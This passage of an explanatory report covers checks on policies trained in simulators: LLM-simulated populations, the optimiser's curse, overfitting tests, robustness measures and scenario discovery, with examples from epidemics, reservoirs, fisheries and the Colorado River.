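Suppose a country taxes the profit on sales of second homes at 20 per cent. In a normal year, owners sell 1,000 homes at an average profit of €100,000, so the tax raises €20 million. The government has twice cut the rate to 10 per cent for a single year, and each time sales doubled to 2,000, so revenue stayed at €20 million. A simulator fitted to this history will predict that a permanent cut would not reduce revenue. But most of the extra sellers had only hurried to catch the low rate. Under a permanent cut nobody needs to hurry, so sales settle at perhaps 1,100 a year and revenue falls to €11 million. The analyst correctly measured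 how owners respond to temporary cuts, but they respond differently to a permanent one.

A learned policy makes this worse because it is a standing rule that people can study. If the policy cuts the rate whenever sales drop below 900, owners have a reason to hold back until that happens. A simulator with a fixed sales response would never produce that behaviour, however many times the search ran it.

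One remedy is to let the simulated people learn too, as Zheng and colleagues did in their tax study. The reviewer then has to ask whether real taxpayers learn as quickly and as selfishly as the simulated ones.

Another option is to stay close to past practice. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) draws on an argument by the economists Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so its past responses remain a usable guide in the meantime. A reviewer can therefore measure how far the policy's actions stray from those in the records. However, nothing keeps a search within the range of past practice unless the designer limits it.

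People also become more careful as cases rise during an epidemic, even without a new rule. In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, Park, Kim and Lee (2021) added a small feedback of this kind to a standard model, which delayed the predicted peak by up to 50 per cent.

The most direct way to check an untried intervention is to try it somewhere. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* describes a trade-off: the operator can learn about actions the simulator does not recommend only by trying them, but expects losses from doing so. The paper proposes a cap on the total loss from these trials. A retailer can set that cap in money, but a health department would have to decide how much illness the trials may cause.

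### Simulated people built from language models

Trials on the public are slow and sometimes unethical, so several research groups propose trying policies on simulated people instead. They give a language model descriptions of a policy and a person, such as a 45-year-old builder who distrusts the government, and ask what that person would do. They combine many such answers to simulate a population. *LLM Economist* (2025) proposes testing tax policy on such a population before any similar system affects real taxpayers.

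In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), of the consultancy PwC, used ten personas to represent the population of the United Arab Emirates during the pandemic. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite estimated how likely each persona was to go to work, shop, take public transport and so on under a given level of restrictions. The team then fitted a formula to Google's published movement data to convert these estimates into changes in movement. On later data, the average error across six categories of movement was 20.7 per cent lower than that of a standard machine-learning forecast.

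That gain comes entirely from workplaces, where the standard forecast was off by 70 points and the simulated population by under 8. Without workplaces, the simulated population's average error is 18 per cent higher than the standard forecast's. The team also checked that stricter rules kept more of the simulated people at home, but claim only that this makes the responses plausible. Both models of the city with the closed schools would pass a check like that.

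Past events are a poor test of a language model's ability to predict. *EconAI* (2026) told its simulated American households about the emergency declaration of March 2020. Unemployment in the simulation rose sharply and stayed high through 2021, much as it did in reality. But the model's training text almost certainly covered those years, so the model may have recalled the outcome rather than predicted it.

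Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, trained policies on a language model's answers. They had real data from four health-coaching studies, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. In one study, the policy decides whether a smoker preparing to quit should get feedback from a human coach, based on the smoker's confidence, how important they think preparing is, and how much they would value feedback. The researchers asked five language models to predict how much effort the smoker would make and how their state of mind would change. They trained policies on 500 predictions per action and compared them with the best policy learned from the real data.

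The policies trained on generated answers did better than random or deliberately bad ones. Only one of the 20 model-study pairings produced a policy that matched the one trained on real data, and that was in the study with the fewest options, where the only choice was whether to give feedback. The models did about as well as human volunteers who made the same predictions, so imagining how people will behave may be difficult for both people and models. Between 40 and 200 real observations per action were enough to estimate people's responses better than any number of generated ones.

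Albers and colleagues tested all the policies in a simulation built from the real data, not on new users, which favours the policy learned from that data. Their language models were also fairly small. But the result is still useful for a government, because a pilot with 200 observations per action is modest in size. Generated answers make most sense before the pilot, to decide which actions to include.

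Several studies from 2026 tested whether simulated people respond to an intervention as real people do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three language models predicted each participant's answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to real data, with an average error of about 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of how much the messages changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions.

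Across countries, the realism of the answers had almost no relation to the accuracy of the estimated effects (the correlation between the two errors was 0.10). Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. The models were weakest at simulating what people do, as opposed to what they think. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in one model's answers. A government that tests a policy on such a simulated population could easily assume that people who approve of the policy will also comply with it.

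The three models in that study were small and already old, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that newer ones estimate the size of effects better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports that three frontier models got the direction of experimental effects right in 79 to 83 per cent of cases, but overstated their size more than a smaller model did. The paper's explanation is that further training makes simulated people too alike. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. If a message moves people by 2 points and their spread is 10, the effect is 0.2, but if simulated people move by the same 2 points with a spread of only 2, it is 1.0. The paper's own specialised model got the direction right in 90.5 per cent of cases, in a test that its developers ran themselves.

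*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites a large comparison by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in which predicted and real effects correlated strongly but the predictions were systematically too large. It also warns that rewording a prompt to describe a different policy can change the kind of person the model simulates, so the groups simulated under the two policies are no longer comparable.

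These tests mostly concern messages and survey experiments, and people may respond differently to a tax or law that leaves them worse off. On this evidence, a simulated population can help screen out ideas that would backfire. But training a policy also requires accurate effect sizes, because a small error can change which of two restriction levels appears better.

### Fitting a simulator to the policies it will train

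Ordinary calibration minimises the average error over past data. A search for high scores doesn't visit situations in the same proportions as the past data, and it may settle exactly where the simulator is too generous. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore propose a different target:

minimise, over simulators M̂, the largest value, over policies π, of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

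V_π(M) is the total score policy π would earn in the real world M, and V_π(M̂) is its score in the simulator M̂. Under this definition, the best simulator is the one for which the largest gap between the two scores, across all policies, is smallest. Details that don't affect any policy's score can be left out of the simulator, no matter how badly it then predicts them.

Nobody can compute this gap directly, because that would require the real score of every policy. Dann and colleagues instead train an adversarial policy whose reward is the simulator's prediction error, so it learns to reach situations where the simulator is most wrong. They collect real data there, refit the simulator and repeat. On five control tasks, such as making a simulated robot hop, this cut the error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On a pendulum task, the error in sensitive situations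 fell from 0.178 to 0.081 but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so anyone choosing by average error, as in ordinary validation, would have picked the simulator that was worse in sensitive situations.

The researchers also trained policies entirely inside the fitted simulators. With their method, these policies came close to the best possible result on four tasks, while policies from a conventionally fitted simulator failed on three of them. Each method first used a million steps in the "real" environment, which was itself a physics program. A city can't do the same, because it would have to repeatedly impose the restrictions it understands least to learn about them. Repeated trials are easier in a laboratory, and *Bias-Aware Adjoint Calibration and Optimal Control of Stochastic Multiscale Bioprocess Digital Twins* (2026) alternates real experiments, calibration and policy training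 for biological manufacturing.

Cao and colleagues work with existing data. Their supply-chain study uses a second program to find prediction errors that would change which action ranks best, and to give those errors more weight when fitting the simulator. *Temporal-Difference Calibration of Black-Box Simulators* (2026) adjusts a simulator's parameters to get a policy's long-run score right, without access to the simulator's internal equations. Neither method can supply information about actions missing from the data.

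An agency could still use the adversarial idea without experimenting on anyone, by taking two simulators that fit the past equally well and searching for the policy on which their predictions differ most. In the city with the closed schools, the search would soon find the policy of closing only one of the two, and the city would know which question to spend its research money on.

### What a reviewer should have in writing

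The reviewer should get the evidence on paper before training starts, because once an attractive policy exists, its developers and the minister who likes it have a reason to overlook flaws in the simulator. Salesforce's simulation card covers data sources and assumptions. A reviewer needs rather more than that:

- The exact version of the code, the machine and settings that produced the reported results, and a list of test cases with the expected and actual answers.
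- The dates and sources of the calibration and test data, and who had seen the test data before the parameters were final. If the simulator uses a language model, the developers should state whether its training text covers the test period.
- A range for each influential parameter, with the source of the range, and at least two sets of parameters that fit the past about equally well but imply different things about policy. Later tests can then use all of them.
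- A table of every action the policy may take, showing how often it occurs in the data and whether it ever occurs alone. For actions with no record, the table should state where the assumed effect came from.
- An account of how people in the simulator can react to the rule, including whether they can anticipate it.
- The size of error that would stop the project, agreed before anyone runs the tests.

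The table of actions is probably the quickest to read and the most revealing. If it contains an action that no government has taken, and the developers have no evidence for its assumed effect, the reviewer can bar the policy from using that action until a trial has produced data.

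## Detecting a policy that has overfitted to its simulator

A simulator can pass every check on the reviewer's list and still score some policies wrongly, and a search that tries millions of policies is likely to select one of those. Suppose a simulator scores some policies too high and others too low, but is right on average. A health department will adopt the policy with the highest score, and a policy that the simulator overrates is more likely to come top than an equally good one that it underrates. The adopted policy's score will therefore tend to be too high.

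### The optimiser's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. The web page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option can expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

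The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose 100 lockdown rules are each worth 50 points, and a computer scores them with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 52.5 on average. With 1,000 rules it will be about 53.2, and with a million, about 54.9.

A real search differs from this in two ways. Most of its million versions are small variations on one another, so the simulator's errors on them are similar, and far fewer than a million of those errors are independent. But the search also keeps altering the rules that score well instead of picking rules at random, so later versions drift towards whatever the simulator scores too highly.

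In practice some rules are better than others. Suppose their true worth varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 1, exactly as much as the errors do. A rule's score is its worth plus an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and the best of 100 scores will average 50 + 2.5 × 1.41, or about 53.5. Worth and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's lead. The rule that appears to be 3.5 points better than average is really about 1.8 points better, and the other half of its lead is an illusion. In general:

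real share of the lead = variance of true worth / (variance of true worth + variance of errors)

If the errors are half as large, 80 per cent of the lead is real, compared with only 20 per cent if they are twice as large. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, likewise report that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. They published the correction because the simulation model behind their original figures contained a mistake.

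Choosing the winner still makes sense despite the curse, because it is 1.8 points better than a rule picked at random. The curse does harm when officials accept a costly or unreadable policy because they expect the full 3.5 points. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates before comparing them, which can change which option wins. Suppose one rule stays close to past practice and scores 2 points above average, with a typical error of 0.5. A more unusual rule scores 3 points above average, but the simulator's typical error for rules like that is 2. If true worth varies by 1, as before, the familiar rule's expected real lead is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points, and the unusual rule's is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

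To make this adjustment, the analyst has to know how large the errors are. Running the simulator again will reveal only some of them.

### Overfitting to events and overfitting to assumptions

Every run of a simulator combines random events, such as who infects whom, with assumptions that stay the same from run to run, such as the date a vaccine arrives. A policy can overfit to either. The invented scores below are for two learned policies and a hand-written rule with three thresholds.

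| Simulated epidemics | Policy A | Policy B | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | −2,000 | −2,000 | −2,300 |
| New epidemics, same assumptions | −2,500 | −2,020 | −2,310 |
| New epidemics, vaccine three months late | −3,100 | −3,400 | −2,900 |

Policy A overfitted to the particular epidemics it trained on, and it does worse than the hand-written rule on new ones. Policy B does nearly as well on new epidemics as on the old ones, so a reviewer who stopped at the second row would approve it. But it had overfitted to the simulator's assumption about the vaccine, and more runs of the same simulator would not have exposed the problem. The AI Economist's policy, which loosened restrictions simply because time had passed, could also pass the test in the second row.

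All three rules do worse when the vaccine is late, as expected in a worse epidemic, so a falling score alone is not a sign of overfitting. The reviewer should compare the learned policy with either the rule in force or a simple hand-written one. Each test should run both policies on exactly the same simulated events and measure how much better the learned policy does.

Developers can largely prevent overfitting to events by training on thousands of different simulated epidemics. Overfitting to assumptions is harder to deal with, because someone has to supply different assumptions, another model or real data.

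### Testing on events the search has not seen

Before training starts, the developers should set aside two groups of event sequences, such as simulated epidemics or decades of river flow. They should use one group to choose among the trained policies and the other only once, to score the chosen policy. If they used the same group for both, the optimiser's curse would inflate the final score. For example, if 20 trained policies were equally good, the one that did best on the test sequences would look almost two standard errors better than it is.

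Suppose a learned policy beat the comparison rule by 300 points in training. On 200 new epidemics it wins by an average of 40 points, and the difference varies between epidemics with a standard deviation of 850. The standard error of the average is 850 / √200, or about 60 points. The advantage has fallen by 260 points, more than four standard errors, which is a clear warning of overfitting to events. The true advantage on new epidemics could easily be zero, so the policy's score no longer justifies adopting it.

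Weather is harder to simulate than epidemics, and a historical record contains only a few great floods. Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020), in *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting*, point out that searches for reservoir policies tend to overfit to the sequence of floods and droughts in the record. They studied Folsom Reservoir in California, where storing water for supply conflicts with leaving room for floods. Their policies were binary trees, chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a decision.

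According to the study's data repository (2020), the researchers trained 30 trees on the actual inflows from 1982 to 2016 and another 30 on resampled versions of the same years, using a different version for each tree. They made these versions by rearranging recorded daily flows into new sequences, guided by estimates of the river's annual flow going back to the year 900. They then tested the trees on 30 sequences made in the same way from the years 1923 to 1981, which they had not used for training.

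Brodeur and colleagues improved both water supply and flood control on the unseen sequences, with the same amount of computing, by choosing trees based on their results on data outside the training set and combining the advice of several trees in certain ways. However, the combined advice of several trees is harder to follow than that of one, which is a drawback for an agency that must explain its decisions.

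The Folsom test is stricter than a random split of one record because the test years come from a different part of the century. But the training and test years both come from the same river's past, so the test can't show whether a tree depends on future floods resembling past ones.

### Testing on parameter values the search has not seen

Calibration leaves a range of plausible values for many parameters, as it did for the 19 that Edeling and colleagues varied in CovidSim. The developers can draw many combinations from those ranges, train the policy on some of them and test it on the rest. The policy may have overfitted if it loses to the comparison rule on a substantial share of the held-out combinations, or does much worse there than a policy trained on those combinations would.

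Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, turned that second comparison into a measurement. They start from what they call the simulation optimisation bias:

bias = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ]

J(θ, ξ) is the score of policy θ in a simulator with parameter values ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average score over n random draws of those values. The first term is the best score a search can reach on n draws, averaged over many repetitions. The second is the best average score any policy can reach over the whole range of values. The bias can't be negative because, on any n draws, the search could return the policy that is best over the whole range, and it returns a different policy only if that policy scores higher on those draws.

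In one illustration, a person will be shot straight up by a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which. They want to fly as low as possible and can adjust only the spring. If they search for the best setting using 30 random draws of the planet, the one they find appears to give a flight about 0.9 metres lower than the lowest average height any setting can really achieve. This bias shrinks as the number of draws grows.

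In a realistic problem nobody can calculate the second term, so Muratore and colleagues estimate how far a given policy falls short of the best one available. They train the candidate policy on one set of random parameter values, then train several reference policies on fresh sets. They compare each reference policy with the candidate on the reference's own set, using the same starting conditions and noise for both. The reference has an advantage there, so the measured gap is, on average, a cautious overestimate of the true one. If the upper end of the gap's confidence interval is above a preset limit, they discard the candidate and train a new one on more parameter values.

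The team tried the method on two machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball in its centre and a cart that moves to keep a pole upright. Policies trained only on the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained on varied parameter values mostly worked, including those from a rival method that doesn't estimate the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence for varying the parameters than for estimating the gap.

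Every policy performed worse on the real cart than in simulation. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear. The simulator didn't model the gear, so no range of parameter values would have included it. They say that their estimate assumes the real machine falls within the simulated range, and that no known method can estimate how a policy will transfer to a world outside that range. A government that uses this test will also be unable to detect problems caused by what its simulator leaves out, so it needs to test policies in rival models too. The test also takes a lot of computation, because developers have to train several policies for each one they might use.

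### Which scenarios to train on

Developers who can't train a policy on every scenario have to choose some, and the choice affects how well the policy does in other scenarios. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, tested this on a model of three large reservoirs in northern California, including Folsom. They used the years 2070 to 2100 from 97 climate projections. Their search adjusted 34 numbers in the existing operating rules, with five objectives including flood control, water supply and hydropower.

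For each projection, the researchers calculated the regret of the current rules against policies optimised for that projection alone, as if the operators knew the future. They then sorted the projections into three groups by regret, streamflow and snowpack, and split each group at random into training and test scenarios.

| Group | Training scenarios | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| High regret | 13 | 12 |
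| Low regret, wet | 17 | 16 |
| Low regret, dry | 20 | 19 |
| All | 50 | 47 |

Policies trained on the 13 high-regret scenarios did better on the full set of 47 test scenarios than policies trained on all 37 low-regret ones, and no worse than policies trained on all 50. Training them took 9,733 hours of computing, including the time spent calculating regret, instead of 24,500. They probably did well because the high-regret scenarios contain more varied extremes, so the search has to find rules that cope with them.

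Training on more scenarios didn't always produce better policies. In the wet test scenarios, the best policies came from training on the high-regret and wet groups together, and adding low-regret dry scenarios to a training set made the results worse. This complicates the choice of training scenarios for an agency that doesn't know whether the future will be wet or dry.

The comparison between 13 and 50 scenarios has two limitations. Most differences between training sets on the full test set were not statistically significant, and failing to find a difference among 47 scenarios doesn't prove there is none. Cohen and colleagues also discarded every policy that failed to beat the current rules in all the test scenarios before scoring the rest. An agency can't filter policies by how they will perform in the real future, so its results would probably be worse than the published ones. It still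 seems sound to draw the more modest lesson that the training set should include the scenarios where current practice performs worst.

### Retraining the policy and removing inputs

A number called the seed determines the random choices made during training. The developers should train the policy with perhaps ten different seeds and test all ten resulting policies on the held-out tests. If they report only the best one, the optimiser's curse applies again. If the scores vary widely, the search is unreliable, and the chosen policy may have scored best by luck.

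The reviewer should compare the ten policies' actions as well as their scores. Suppose they all score about the same, but at 120 cases six of them choose restriction level 1 and four choose level 2. The disagreement may be harmless, because the two levels may be about equally good. But it means the simulator gives no real reason to prefer either, so officials can decide on other grounds, such as ease of enforcement. Agreement between seeds is only limited evidence against overfitting, because ten searches in the same faulty simulator can all exploit the same fault.

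Some inputs, such as the day number or an identifier for a region or a particular run, are suspect because they predict events in the simulator for reasons that won't hold in the real world. A quick check is to hold the input constant in the finished policy and see how much the score falls. The proper test is to retrain the policy without it. If the new policy scores about as well, the developers should leave the input out. If the score falls sharply, someone should explain why the input helps so much. If the only explanation is a regularity of the simulator, that is a warning sign.

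Removing the day number may not remove the problem, because other inputs can also indicate how much time has passed. For example, the total number of people who have recovered only goes up. The reviewer should therefore also change the timing, by starting the epidemic two months later or moving the vaccine's arrival, and check whether the policy still responds sensibly to current case numbers.

### Measuring how far the policy strays from the data

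All these tests still run inside the simulator, so they are of little use for situations that it models wrongly under every parameter value and seed. The reviewer can at least check whether the policy mostly operates in situations that real data cover.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state 50 times a second, and a policy learns to walk using only those predictions. Singh rebuilt the simulator from 200 seconds of recorded walking that the original researchers had released, and found the rebuilt versions accurate on parts of the recording held back from training.

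Singh then trained one policy in each of three rebuilt simulators and tested the policies in a separate physics model of the robot. All three fell in every one of 80 episodes, while a policy trained in the original team's released simulator fell in only 10 per cent. In their own simulators, the three policies that always fell had scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and the other had scored 2.07. Scores from different simulators aren't strictly comparable, but anyone choosing by score would have picked a policy that always fell.

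The recording explains much of this. None of its 10,000 rows shows a fall, so the simulators had no examples of failure to learn from. At most 0.2 per cent of the imagined episodes ended in a fall. The policies had found movements that the simulators wrongly rewarded. These movements took them to states and actions 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original team's walking policy. The ratio was 1.9 for the policy trained in the released simulator.

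A government's data can have the same gap. If a region's hospitals have never run out of beds, a simulator fitted to its records may represent them as able to treat any number of patients equally well, and a search will then find policies that let cases rise. The reviewer should check whether the data contain any examples of the disaster the policy is supposed to prevent.

Singh also trained two policies in a fourth rebuilt simulator. One stood still and the other fell in every episode. Retraining from several seeds is meant to catch this kind of disagreement. The policy that stood still would have scored perfectly on a count of falls, so testers need to choose their measure carefully.

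Singh found that making a simulator's predictions more accurate did not lead to better policies. Singh made 18 copies of the released simulator and briefly trained each on data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion in that model more accurately over short horizons, but 13 produced policies that failed. Checking whether a trusted policy still walked in each simulator was a better guide. The results of that test had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies later walked, though Singh warns that the test may only measure how far each copy had moved from the original.

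A government can use this check if it already has a written rule. For a fishery, it would apply the existing catch rule to the simulated fish surveys year by year, and compare the resulting catches and stocks with what really happened. This is a harder test for the simulator than replaying the recorded catches, because errors in the simulated surveys lead to wrong catch limits, which lead to further errors.

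Singh did the audit alone, with AI assistance, and no other group has reproduced the results. The policies fell in a physics simulator, not on a real robot. They also had little training, and even the best ones fell often. These limits seem unlikely to explain why three policies fell every time, but the ratios of 6.6 and 7.9 come from one simulated robot with one gait, so they aren't suitable as thresholds for a lockdown policy.

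To make a similar measurement for a city, an analyst would describe each simulated week by its case count, trend, season and restriction level, and find the most similar week in the city's records. After dividing each quantity by its usual spread, the analyst would calculate the distance between the two weeks, which shows how unfamiliar the simulated week is. The analyst would then compare the average distance under the learned policy with the average under the current rule.

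A policy must depart somewhat from the past to improve on it, so the share of its advantage that comes from unfamiliar weeks is more informative than the size of the departure. If the policy beats the current rule by 300 points but earns 260 of them in weeks unlike any on record, most of its advantage rests on untested assumptions. The city could restrict the policy to familiar situations and see whether the remaining 40 points are worth having.

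Reviewers can estimate a simulator's uncertainty without doing this work, usually by training several versions of the simulator and measuring how much their predictions differ. Singh tested such an estimate in the released robot simulator. For predictions two seconds ahead, larger disagreements went with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the true outcome fell within the predicted margin only 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 68 per cent expected from a sound estimate. A reviewer can use such disagreement to decide which of a policy's actions to investigate first, but shouldn't treat it as a margin of error.

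## Testing whether a policy holds up under other assumptions

A lockdown policy can pass every check for overfitting and still fail in a city whose residents stop obeying it after two months, if nobody simulated such a city. To find out how far a policy's results depend on the developers' assumptions, a reviewer has to change the assumptions, run the policy again and compare it with an alternative, such as the existing rule. Most policies will do well under some assumptions and badly under others, so someone also has to decide how much weight to give each result.

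### Which assumptions to change

Parameters, such as how fast a virus spreads or how many young fish survive each year, are the easiest assumptions to change because they are numbers in a file. The reviewer can start with the ranges from calibration but should go beyond them wherever an expert can give a reason, since people tend to set such ranges too narrowly.

Changing how the simulated residents behave takes more work. They might tire of restrictions, travel to a neighbouring city with looser ones, or rush to the shops the day before a new level starts. Someone has to write code for each of these behaviours, which is probably why developers often leave them out.

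Simulated governments usually act at once and exactly as the policy recommends. A real health department may receive Monday's case count on Thursday, take two weeks to get a new restriction level approved, and then find that half the bars have stayed open. The reviewer can test for this by delaying the observations and the action in the simulation, and by letting only part of the action take effect. Tuna scientists run tests of this kind on catch rules. ICCAT's list of bluefin studies includes one on how the adopted rule performs when surveys are missing and another on the effect of carrying over part of the eastern catch limit.

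Officials may also restrict a policy before they agree to use it, in which case the restricted version is the one to test. Fishing fleets dislike sudden cuts, so in 2022 ICCAT's members asked about rules that could raise a catch limit by up to 20 per cent at a time but lower it by no more than 10 per cent. According to ICCAT's *Report of the Second Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2 on Bluefin Tuna* (2022), rules with that restriction failed the safety standard. The scientists recommended allowing cuts of 30 per cent so that rules could respond faster when the fish declined.

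The model's structure, meaning its equations and what it leaves out, is the hardest thing to vary. The sensitivity grid in the AI Economist study did not vary it. To test a lockdown policy against a different structure, the reviewer needs a second model in which, say, immunity wears off or a new variant appears. Economists test interest-rate rules in a similar way, by running them in rival models of the economy.

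### How to choose the scenarios

If each uncertain parameter takes five values, a grid of two parameters has 25 scenarios, and it is easy to see where the policy starts to lose, but a grid of eight has 390,625. Reviewers therefore usually sample scenarios at random once they have more than a few parameters. A common refinement, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each parameter's range into as many equal bands as there are scenarios and uses each band once, so no part of any single range goes untested.

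Sampling can still miss rare combinations. Suppose a policy fails only if compliance, the vaccine's arrival date and the speed of the virus are each in the worst tenth of their ranges. That is one combination in a thousand, so a simple random sample of 1,000 scenarios has a 37 per cent chance of including none of the failures.

The reviewer can run a second search that holds the policy fixed and adjusts the assumptions to make it do as badly as possible. It is more useful to maximise the policy's shortfall against the comparison rule than to minimise its score, which will mostly turn up terrible epidemics in which every policy does badly. The search will also move to the edges of the ranges and combine values that could hardly occur together, so someone who knows the subject has to check the results. Even a realistic worst case doesn't show how likely the failure is, so it makes sense to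 test the policy on a random sample of assumptions as well.

### How the choice of measure changes the winner

Suppose a health department has run three policies in three scenarios, with the invented scores below. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Residents comply | Some comply | Compliance collapses | Mean | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
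| B | 85 | 82 | 68 | 78.3 | 68 | 15 |
| C | 72 | 72 | 70 | 71.3 | 70 | 28 |

Mean performance is the policy's average score across the scenarios, and the worst case is its lowest score. Maximum regret is the most the policy falls short of the best score in any scenario. Policy B falls short by 15 points in the first scenario (100 − 85), 8 in the second and 2 in the third, so its maximum regret is 15.

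The department will choose A if it goes by the mean, B if it wants the smallest maximum regret, and C if it wants the best worst case. All three criteria use the same numbers, but they differ in how much the department is willing to give up in good conditions for protection in bad ones. That is a value judgement, so more epidemiology can't settle it.

The mean in the table treats the scenarios as equally likely. The department may have no idea how likely a collapse in compliance is, but it can work out how the best choice of policy depends on that probability. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, A has the highest mean as long as the chance of collapse is below 39 per cent. B has the highest mean between 39 and 85 per cent, and C does above that. Officials who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is below 39 per cent.

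Judging policies by their worst case is very cautious. Policy C scores 13 points lower than B if residents comply and 10 lower if only some do, but 2 higher if compliance collapses. Choosing C would make sense if hospitals ran out of beds at a score of 69, but otherwise the 2-point gain seems too small to justify the losses.

Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a policy D that scores 40, 40 and 100. Nobody would choose D, since its mean is only 60 and its maximum regret is 60. But D raises the best score in the third scenario from 70 to 100, so B's maximum regret rises to 32 and C's to 30, and C now has the lowest. The department should therefore ask who drew up the list of alternatives.

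Agencies often prefer to count the share of scenarios in which a policy meets a standard, because the result is easy to explain. With a standard of 70 points, C passes in all three scenarios and each of the others passes in two. With a standard of 90, A passes in two and the others in none. Because the standard affects which policy does best, officials should set it before they see the scores. They should also keep in mind that the count treats a near miss and a disaster alike. Publishing the full table would let readers with other priorities make their own choice.

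### Training for robustness and testing for it

Developers can try to produce a robust policy by varying the simulator during training. There are two main ways of doing it:

randomised training: choose θ to maximise the average of J(θ, ξ) over ξ

worst-case training: choose θ to maximise the lowest value of J(θ, ξ) over ξ

In randomised training, the computer draws new assumptions for each simulated epidemic. In worst-case training, a second program adjusts the assumptions, within set limits, to lower the policy's score, and the policy adapts. If the table's three policies and scenarios were the only ones, randomised training would return A and worst-case training would return C. The developers therefore make the value judgement when they choose a training method, possibly without telling the department.

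Worst-case training can also produce very cautious policies. If the second program is always allowed to add a more infectious variant, the best policy may be never to reopen the schools. The limits on that program determine how cautious the policy will be, so they deserve as much attention as the objective.

Muratore and colleagues' trials on real machines suggested that varied training is worthwhile, but a policy trained this way may still not be robust. Suppose the vaccine arrives in month 10 in half of the training scenarios and in month 14 in the other half. Whenever month 10 passes without a vaccine, one arrives in month 14, so the policy can learn to start lifting restrictions in month 13. It will score well in any test that uses only those two dates. But if the real vaccine arrives in month 18, infections will rise for five months.

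A test can show whether a policy depends on its training assumptions only if the test scenarios differ in kind from the training ones. The reviewer could hold back a whole type of event from training, such as a very late vaccine, or test the policy in a model that another team wrote. If the developers then change the policy because of the results, they have in effect trained on the test, and the reviewer needs new scenarios.

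### Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

Officials who learn that a policy failed in 200 of 1,000 scenarios will want to know what those 200 have in common. Scenario discovery, which grew out of work at RAND in the 2000s, is a method for finding a short description of the scenarios where a policy fails.

The reviewer first defines failure, for instance as running out of hospital beds, and records the assumptions and result of every run. An algorithm then starts with all 1,000 scenarios and trims a small slice from one end of one parameter's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining scenarios. It repeats this until a few simple conditions describe the scenarios left. Suppose it arrives at "compliance below 60 per cent and vaccine after month 12", which describes 180 scenarios, 150 of them failures.

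Coverage and density measure how good the description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that the description includes, here 150 of 200, or 75 per cent. Density is the share of the described scenarios that are failures, here 150 of 180, or 83 per cent. Adding more conditions usually raises density and lowers coverage. Officials who watch only compliance and the vaccine would not foresee the 50 failures outside the description.

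The policy failed in 20 per cent of the scenarios, but this doesn't mean it has a 20 per cent chance of failing, because the reviewer chose the ranges and sampled them evenly, and real conditions may not follow that distribution. But officials can discuss whether compliance is likely to fall below 60 per cent, which is a much easier question than whether the policy is robust.

The conditions under which a learned policy fails may also point to a fault in it. If it fails mainly when the epidemic starts in July, and the hand-written rule does not, the policy has probably learned to depend on the calendar when it shouldn't.

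### The Colorado River after 2026

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico, mostly through two reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. The federal guidelines for operating the reservoirs and dividing shortages date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. The river has carried much less water since 2000 than it did in the twentieth century, and nobody can confidently predict how much it will carry in the 2040s.

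The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the dams, tested each proposed set of rules in its river simulator under hundreds of possible sequences of flow, rather than planning for the single most likely future. It then calculated the share of futures in which each set met a standard, such as keeping Lake Powell high enough for its dam to generate electricity. It also looked for the conditions that separated success from failure, such as the average flow over the driest years. A negotiator can compare that flow with the river's recent record to judge how risky the rules are.

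In January 2026 Reclamation published a draft environmental impact statement with five alternatives, including taking no new action, and did not say which it preferred. Two months earlier, the seven states that share the river had missed a federal deadline to agree on who would take less water. The robustness figures could not resolve that disagreement, because the alternatives differ in who takes less water as well as in how often the reservoirs run low.

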